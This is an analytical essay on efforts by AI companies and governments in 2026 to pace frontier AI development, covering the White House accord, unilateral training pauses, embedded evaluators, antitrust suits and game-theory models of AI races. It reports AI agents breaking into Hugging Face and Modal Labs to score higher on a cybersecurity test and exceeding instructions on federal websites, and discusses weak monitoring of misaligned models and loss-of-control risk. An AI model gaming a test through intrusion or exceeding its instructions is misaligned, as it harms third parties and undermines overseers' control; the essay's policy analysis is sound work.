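The owners of American nuclear plants began policing one another after an accident at one of the plants. AI companies had a smaller warning in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed training new models, and six companies had signed a joint safety promise at the White House, but none of them had agreed with its rivals to develop AI more slowly.

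### From a staff letter to a White House accord

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Mowshowitz estimates that about 4 per cent of the companies' staff signed, and 1.9 per cent at Google, although the share was much higher among the best-known names (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 2026).

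A week later, the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules for the most advanced models. Officials did not publish the result (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), so companies that did not attend could not easily tell what the others had accepted.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. He thought that even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

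- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that the second step required the whole industry, and that governments would have to help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

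OpenAI's leaders also said they were willing to act alone. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote in an essay that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but that broader measures were required (quoted in Pedro, 2026). According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), Altman wrote that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing does not mean stopping.

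On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the one-page document. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and keep them from hacking other systems;
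- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would make several of these checks compulsory and let the government block the training or release of unsafe models. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes their reasoning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if people cannot understand it.

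### What each company did alone

Anthropic and OpenAI both took some steps without waiting for rivals, but wanted stricter measures to apply to everyone.

| Company | What it did alone | What it wanted all developers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Admitted embedded evaluators; put off training its next model; began testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one | Admit evaluators by law; wait 60 to 90 days; submit to a government power to block unsafe models |
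| OpenAI | Paused training in July and September; published measurements of its training progress | Stay below common capability limits until people can monitor AI better |

Anthropic's 14-day trial is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to impose. A company that waits alone can fall behind, because its rivals can use their newest models for research in the meantime, but no company falls behind if they all wait. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security research during the 14 days, once it has confirmed that internal use is safe.

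OpenAI announced its second pause in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

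Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety had not improved enough by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a shift makes pacing easier to sustain.

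Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had also just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At twice its earlier speed, a company that made no progress for six weeks would still achieve in a year what used to take it 2 × (52 − 6) = 92 weeks.

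Both companies may have had reasons to stop that did not depend on their rivals. OpenAI's two pauses followed trouble with its own agents, which exposed it to lawsuits and political anger. Anthropic had seen similar, though less severe, incidents. Amodei said none of them prompted its delay. If so, the delay is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that a company will give up time voluntarily. But Congress was also more likely to pass a safety law after the November elections, and Amodei said Anthropic's steps showed that it believed in the rules he was proposing. Anthropic may have gained by showing that it could work under such a law.

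OpenAI made restarting conditional on its own safeguards, and Anthropic on its own progress on safety and security, but neither mentioned a rival in its condition. A company playing something like tit-for-tat would have said it would wait as long as the others did. The two companies may have influenced each other, but the delays are weak evidence of whether the threat of a renewed race could keep several companies in a longer slowdown.

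### Would the accord enforce itself?

The White House accord was a joint promise, so we can ask whether it could be self-enforcing. Such an agreement has to include the rivals who matter and clearly define a breach. The parties must also be able to detect a breach soon enough to respond, and care enough about the future for the threat of that response to deter them.

The six signatories are all American, and Nvidia is better known for selling chips than for building models. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who attended the meeting but did not sign. In November, ten AI companies and six governments backed a separate declaration, the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems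 that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google and Meta, two of their largest competitors, did not.

**A breach is hard to define.** The accord sets no limit on speed or capability, so a company could race as fast as it liked and still comply. Mark Zuckerberg, who had rejected calls for an industry slowdown that same month, could sign without contradicting himself. The safety promises also leave a lot of room for interpretation. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. If one company hired a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, both could claim to have complied.

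In November, Pachocki proposed setting common limits based on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text (lower is better). He expected further transformative capabilities once models reached a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree not to pass a chosen limit until they could understand and monitor AI better, for example by replacing the current method, which is to read the reasoning a model writes out. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for tracking progress and credits OpenAI for publishing its own figures even though they help competitors.

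A common numerical limit would not restrict companies equally if they calculated the number differently. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict a word equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 2. A company that treats the word as one token would score 2 per token, while one that splits it into two would score 1 and look closer to the limit, although its model was no better. Scoring each model per character would remove this difference, provided that every company used the same test text and none trained on it.

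A limit on computing power would be easier to define, but a company could respect it and still advance quickly by improving its algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities.

**Rivals might not see a breach for months.** Under the accord, each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board. Other companies would learn of a failure only if someone made it public or an accident revealed it. If the companies later agreed to pause training, one that secretly trained for three months could gain a three-month lead before anyone responded, which is about the usual gap between the leading American companies.

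**A breach has no fixed penalty.** The accord is not legally enforceable, but Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that break their public promises. Whether this deters anyone depends on the size of the penalty and how likely it is. If a company would gain $1 billion by breaking a promise and has a 10 per cent chance of being punished, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion to deter it. The signatories also did not say how they would respond if one of them cheated. They could not threaten to end a slowdown, because they had not agreed to one.

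How much the companies value the future is hardest to judge. Anthropic would probably not have delayed pretraining until January if it had expected the winner of the race to emerge by then. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, which suggests that investors did not regard six weeks as ruinous. But the shares had fallen the week before, and the essay announcing the delay contained other news about the business. A delay of a year or more would be a much better test, because it could make a company fall behind the leaders.

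### What can an embedded evaluator see?

Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They would work inside a company, much as bank supervisors sometimes do, and check whether it followed its own safety rules. They would also report incidents and examine both the company's finished products and how it trains its models. By late November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

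Someone with this access should easily notice some breaches. A large training run takes up so much computing power and staff time for weeks that it would be hard to hide from someone who can inspect the company's computing schedule and talk to its engineers. Evaluators could tell whether Anthropic waited until January, or whether a researcher used a new model to improve the next one during the 14 days. They could also compare a company's private evidence with its public claims. METR did this in October, when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to believe the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

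Evaluators are less able to establish that a model is safe. In the same review, METR guessed that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It doubted that the methods in Anthropic's report would have detected a higher risk. Better access does not solve this problem if nobody has a reliable test for hidden misalignment. Evaluators also cannot easily decide how much small-scale research a company may do while it claims to be slowing down, unless the promise sets a limit.

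An evaluator who sees a breach may not be free to tell competitors about it. When METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might help other developers. That concern is reasonable, since details that prove how fast a company is moving may also show others how to catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing how close rivals are can itself lead teams to take more risks.

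An evaluator could reduce this problem by reporting only what rivals need to know. During a pause, it might report whether a company has started a prohibited training run, but not the company's methods or the model's abilities. A report within a week would cut the three-month head start in the earlier example to about a week. But rivals would have to trust the evaluator, even though the accord lets each company choose its own auditor. They would also have to be sure that the company could not stop the report or end the evaluator's access when the answer was inconvenient.

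Evaluators also need to be inside every company that could break the agreement. If Anthropic admits them and a competitor does not, the competitor can check Anthropic's conduct and no longer has to fear a secret training run there. That has some value, but Anthropic still cannot check the competitor's conduct.

### What happened to earlier promises?

AI companies had made joint promises before. In July 2023, seven of them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their systems before release and protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers a thief would need to copy them. Nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was about half the available points, and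 OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on it. Some companies may have had good security that they kept secret, so outsiders could not tell from the low scores whether they had broken their word.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further by promising to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. All five AI developers that later signed the White House accord took part.

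Many companies have published a framework, which was the easier half of this promise. The promise to stop has proved less firm. Each company set its own thresholds, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Its later delay shows that it could still pause, but it could now decide case by case when to do so.

The White House accord improves on these promises by requiring an outside check of each company's controls and making a board committee responsible for acting on the results. But it has no condition for stopping, which the Seoul promise did. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If that is right, six-week delays and better audits fall far short of what is needed.

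### A secret that two rivals kept

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI acted together on a narrower problem, announcing in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. Both companies also moved up their own switch to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027.

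Keeping these methods secret was much easier than slowing down. The two companies and their customers all use the internet's encryption, so an attack that anyone could copy would hurt them as well as the public. Neither company had to stop training a model or give up sales. The main temptation was probably to publish first and take credit for a major discovery. A joint announcement let them share the credit without revealing how the attacks worked.

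Each developer would also know at once if the other published its methods, although not if someone leaked or used them in secret. The secrecy is needed only for a limited time, because the methods become less dangerous as banks, governments and websites replace the vulnerable algorithms. But another developer could make a similar discovery before they finish, since two have already done so separately.

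## Who can lose from an agreement that benefits all its parties?

When Anthropic and OpenAI kept their attacks on encryption secret, everyone who uses the internet gained along with the two companies. Cooperation between rivals can also harm outsiders, because an agreement only has to benefit its parties to be mutually beneficial.

Suppose the two construction firms are in a price war, and the city buys ten projects from them. The firms make a profit of 0.2 on each project, so each firm earns 1. If both bid high instead, the profit on each project rises to 1, but the city buys only six, so each firm earns 3. The city pays 0.8 more for each of those six projects, or 4.8 more in total. It also loses 1.2 by giving up four projects that were worth, on average, 0.3 more to it than their old price.

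| | Price war | Both bid high | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's profit | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Firm B's profit | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| City's position, compared with the price war | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The agreement solves the firms' prisoner's dilemma and is a Pareto improvement for the two of them, but not if the city is counted as a party. Because the city loses more than the firms gain, it could pay them 5 to go back to low bids, and all three would be better off than under the cartel. But this would encourage other firms to form cartels just to be paid for ending them. Competition law instead bans such agreements, deliberately keeping the firms in their dilemma.

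### A slowdown can harm outsiders or protect them

If AI companies slow down together, their users wait longer for better models, and so do start-ups that build products on those models, though start-ups that compete with the leading companies may get a chance to catch up. Some patients may die before AI helps find a treatment. But an AI disaster could also harm people who never use AI, and a company that looks only at its profits ignores most of their losses.

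Suppose a one-year joint slowdown would cost outsiders $100 billion in delayed benefits, and a disaster would cost them $20 trillion but the companies only $500 billion. Outsiders gain from the slowdown if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points. The table shows each side's net gain in billions of dollars, first if the slowdown lowers the companies' profit by $10 billion, and then if it raises their profit by $5 billion because they spend less trying to outdo each other.

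| Cut in the chance of disaster | Companies, if slowing costs them 10 | Companies, if slowing earns them 5 | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | −9 | +6 | −60 |
| 1 point | −5 | +10 | +100 |
| 3 points | +5 | +20 | +500 |

If slowing down is costly for the companies, they agree to it only when it cuts the risk by more than 2 points, so they reject many slowdowns that would benefit everyone else. If slowing down is profitable in itself, they agree even when it hardly reduces the risk, and outsiders lose as they do from a price cartel.

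Which of these cases is more realistic depends partly on how fiercely the companies compete. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have no reason to slow down unless AI poses some danger. With four equally matched firms in the same model, racing would shrink their profits faster than pacing would, because each firm's progress mostly takes profit from the others. They would prefer to slow down together even if AI were harmless.

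Outsiders' interests also differ. A person with two years to live loses more from a year's delay than a healthy child does, and the child has more to lose from a disaster. An agreement that benefits outsiders in total can therefore leave many of them worse off.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that they want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement, and that they hope to represent other paying subscribers.

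Customers usually bring an antitrust case because a price has gone up. These plaintiffs allege a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning they pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly than it would have under competition. For example, if a $20-a-month subscription would have been worth $30 a month to a customer next year, and the agreement leaves it worth $27, the customer loses $3 a month.

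Much of their evidence is public. The complaint says that within about an hour of Amodei's essay, Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. The complaint also alleges that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July. It adds that OpenAI's head of global policy confirmed in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks.

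Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object if a company decides by itself to slow down. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested company won't slow down alone.

The case has several weak points. Praising a proposal is not a promise to carry it out, and Altman committed OpenAI only to admitting outside evaluators, which does not limit how fast the company works. OpenAI and Anthropic later announced their delays separately, and the White House accord set no limit on speed. Unless the working group agreed on something more specific in private, the plaintiffs may struggle to prove that an agreement existed.

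The plaintiffs would also have to prove harm. Levine notes that they concede in their complaint that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product, because models take months to develop. Even if improvement slows, they will need to show how good the models would have been without the agreement. That is hard to do for a company like OpenAI, which had its own reasons to pause after its agents attacked other companies.

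If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement to slow down, however, the companies may not be able to defend it on safety grounds. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including plain agreements between rivals to limit output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into that category. Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might refuse to count safety as one of them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction.

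SpaceXAI tried to invoke arbitration and split off from the other defendants, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The case is still at an early stage, and the court has scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

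While one group of outsiders says the four companies have agreed to go too slowly, another has gone to court because it says they are going too fast. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California state court to stop the same four companies and Meta from developing or releasing new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop* reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's property, including their computers.

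### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei expected legal trouble, and in his September essay he asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before they began. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

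Current and former antitrust officials were sceptical, though for different reasons. A legal analysis on Mondaq collects their views:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competitors.
- Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous and defective products, and that AI has no exemption from them.
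- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety. He offered a meeting to any leading AI company with a concern.
- Jonathan Kanter, who used to head the same division, said that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

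Kanter's first claim is right about precautions that benefit a company whatever its rivals do, but not about those that benefit it only if its rivals take them too. Khan's answer is also limited, because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to publish guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition.

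Much of the disagreement is about what the companies would discuss. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's analysis finds this a useful model for sharing information about flaws in AI systems, but not necessarily for agreements on how fast to develop the systems or when to release them. Felstead adds that the risk of a joint pause depends on how firmly the companies commit to it.

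| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Share information about attacks, model flaws and defences | Low, if they leave out prices, costs and business plans |
| Each decide alone to slow down | Low, because they have made no agreement |
| Each hire the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test can stop another's work |
| Promise each other to stop training or delay releases | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |
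| Obey a law that requires all of them to stop | Low, because they are following the law |

An article in ProMarket argues that large companies could break Section 1 of the Sherman Act by sharing sensitive information through Project Glasswing, an alliance meant to guard against threats from AI.

Felstead points out that clear commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make companies trust a pause more, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. A vague understanding is legally safer but less likely to be self-enforcing. Similarly, a weekly report on whether a rival has started a training run would help companies detect cheating sooner, but would also give competitors information about one another's plans.

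Official guidance would only partly solve this problem. Companies would know when the federal agencies intend to sue, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still bring cases. A court hearing those cases might find the guidance persuasive. Felstead considers a law that obliges developers to stop at specified levels of capability the cleanest solution. Such a law would also move the decision from the companies to legislators, who have to answer to users and to people at risk.

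### Is safety regulation a moat?

But companies can influence the laws that govern them. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture". He believes that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and open-source models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He also warns that models would have to queue for government approval while Chinese developers carried on without such limits. Ferguson's remark about moats reflects a similar suspicion, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

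The economic part of the charge is plausible, because many compliance costs do not depend on a company's size. A compliance bill of $100 million would take about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which Kahn put at $65 billion a year in August, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $500 million. Anthropic could therefore gain from such a rule despite paying to comply.

Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. Such exemptions answer much of the charge for small start-ups, but they do less for a company that is just large enough to fall under the rules and wants to challenge the leaders.

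Kahn himself replies that safety rules can be worth having even if they favour large companies. Restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and diners are safer. The comparison supports having some rules, but it is weaker evidence about their effect on competition in AI, because opening a restaurant is much cheaper than training a leading model.

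Chinese state media object that the companies' plans leave China out. *China Daily*, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, called the proposed agreement a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Amodei gave critics grounds for this complaint by writing in his essay that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead.

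### How to tell protection from self-dealing

A company's motives are poor evidence of whether an agreement harms the public, because a rule that benefits Anthropic can also make people safer. Higher prices or slower improvement aren't conclusive evidence either, since both a cartel and a slowdown that prevents a disaster could cause them.

A more useful test is what the companies do with the resources they save. If they spend less on developing new models and keep the difference as profit, the slowdown looks like a cartel. If they move staff and computing power into safety research, as Anthropic did during its delay, they give up at least part of that profit.

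The terms of the agreement also matter. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. A protective agreement would limit dangerous capabilities and relax those limits once independent tests showed that the danger was under control. Companies that wanted to avoid competition would have reason to delay harmless improvements too, discuss prices, keep the limits after the danger had passed, or exclude a newcomer that met the same safety standard.

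A company's support for a law that would cost it money is some evidence of good faith. Amodei's proposal in November, for example, would let the government block Anthropic's own models. But a company can profit from a law that costs it money if the law costs its rivals more. Regulators would therefore need to compare the burden on each company, including those that had no part in drafting the law.

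The most direct evidence would be an independent estimate of how much a slowdown reduces the chance of disaster. In the example above, outsiders would be $60 billion worse off if the slowdown cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points, but $100 billion better off if it cut the risk by 1 point. Nobody can yet measure the risk that precisely. The companies hold much of the relevant evidence, so outsiders have good reason to demand access to it before accepting an agreement the companies designed.

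## Can rival states agree on limits to AI out of self-interest?

A U.S. law can make every American developer slow down, but it can't bind developers in China. Limits that covered both countries would need the consent of both governments. Because no court has authority over both, the limits would last only if each government found them worth keeping.

### When each state would choose to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could meet this condition. By superintelligence they mean AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically relevant work. Two of the seven researchers are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on building it. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing, and their choices depend on four variables:

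- the capability gap, or how far the leader is ahead of the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 if losing a safe race is as good as winning it to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of losing control of the AI, which both states bear, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win;
- technological uncertainty, which determines how strongly a lead in capability affects who wins.

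A state that races gains speed by taking fewer precautions, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. If a pausing state wins, its AI is always safe.

Suppose that the two states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a loss of control −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone wins 81.8 per cent of the time, but each win has a 15 per cent chance of ending in loss of control, so its expected payoff is 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is below 0.5 only if C is above about 1.6, so a state will match its rival's pause only if losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

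Pausing while the rival races is harder to justify, because it makes the world safer only in the 18.2 per cent of cases where the pausing state still wins. The pausing state's expected payoff is 0.182 − 0.818 × 0.15C, compared with 0.425 − 0.15C if it races too, so it pauses only if C is above about 8.9. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, in which each does better to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

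The same formulas give the outcomes for unequal states. Each cell shows the values of C that lead to that outcome.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Trust decides | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

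Roussel and colleagues call these four worlds Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. States that are nearly level have more reason to race, because cutting precautions is then most likely to change who wins. If one of two level states races and the other doesn't, its chance of winning rises by 32 percentage points. A strong leader would rather be careful, because racing alone raises its chance only from 88 to 97 per cent. The laggard may race even if the leader doesn't, because doing so raises its chance from 12 to 38 per cent.

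A modest lead can make a mutual pause harder to reach than parity does. Two evenly matched states can both pause once C reaches 1.6, but if one has a 73 per cent chance of winning, the other will race unless C is at least 2.8.

Uncertainty makes a pause easier. If it doubles to 0.2, racing alone raises a level state's chance of winning to only 68 per cent, and the two thresholds for level states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. This variable represents only doubt about who will win, because someone always wins in the formulas. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and conclude that such doubt leaves more room for a pause. That kind of doubt would shrink the expected prize and the expected disaster in the same proportion, so it would not change the choice. It would favour a pause if racing had costs of its own, such as data centres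 that would be wasted if the project failed.

### How much depends on the cost of losing control?

The results of this model depend almost entirely on C, which measures how bad a government thinks losing control would be. A government that considers it no worse than losing the race (C = 0) will always race against an equal rival, while one that considers it ten times as bad as winning is good will pause even if its rival doesn't. Governments can't determine the right value of C by experiment, and two governments may choose different values.

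The result also depends on the 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. However, the surveys asked about advanced AI in general, whereas the model's figure should cover only the extra risk from racing. If racing gave the same speed but added only a 5 per cent risk, level states would need a C of at least 6.8 before both could pause, and racing would remain a possible outcome until C reached 32.

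In the model, two states that "pause" still develop superintelligence, but they do so safely, and one of them wins the prize. Under a real moratorium, neither state would have superintelligence while the ban lasted. If that left each state no better off than a safe loser, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, so a ban would be harder to sustain than a rule that both states develop AI carefully.

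Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are starting to take the cost more seriously, citing open letters, opinion polls, the AI safety summits and the safety institutes that several countries set up from 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government puts C above a particular threshold.

### Two RAND models

RAND, an American research organisation, has published two models of the same rivalry. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

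Accelerating alone raises a country's expected share of the prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and otherwise it is a stag hunt. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2.

| Shared cost (c) | Accelerate alone | Both baseline | Both accelerate | Baseline alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
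| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |

In the stag hunt, a country should keep to the baseline pace only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, no harm is great enough to make a country slow down alone, because a single accelerating country already exposes both to the full harm. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on how careful the winner is, and a country that pauses might still win. Whether a government thinks its restraint would make anyone safer if its rival carried on therefore matters as much as its estimate of the danger. If a second country racing adds to the risk, Abraham and colleagues' model understates the case for restraint.

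Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, and finds that each makes competition worse. Root finds conditions that could support cooperation to stop the technology spreading only when the model includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time, such as those from misuse or misaligned AI.

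### Does repetition help?

The two RAND papers treat repetition differently. Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI has some chance of arriving in each round and that its arrival ends the game. Until then, each country earns a return on its ordinary AI development. If one country accelerates, its rival accelerates in every round after that.

If the ordinary returns in the table's prisoner's dilemma are the same at either pace, keeping to the baseline is worth 6. A country that accelerates gets 7 if AGI arrives before its rival responds, and 5 if it doesn't. Accelerating is therefore the better choice only if AGI is more likely than not to arrive before the response. If the chance of arrival is 5 per cent a month, the threat of a response still deters acceleration with a delay of up to 13 months. At 20 per cent a month, the delay can be no longer than three months.

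Restraint is even easier to sustain if steady development also earns countries more before AGI arrives, for instance by avoiding accidents that turn customers away. But if faster development earns more, a distant AGI can make restraint harder, because countries would collect the extra earnings for longer.

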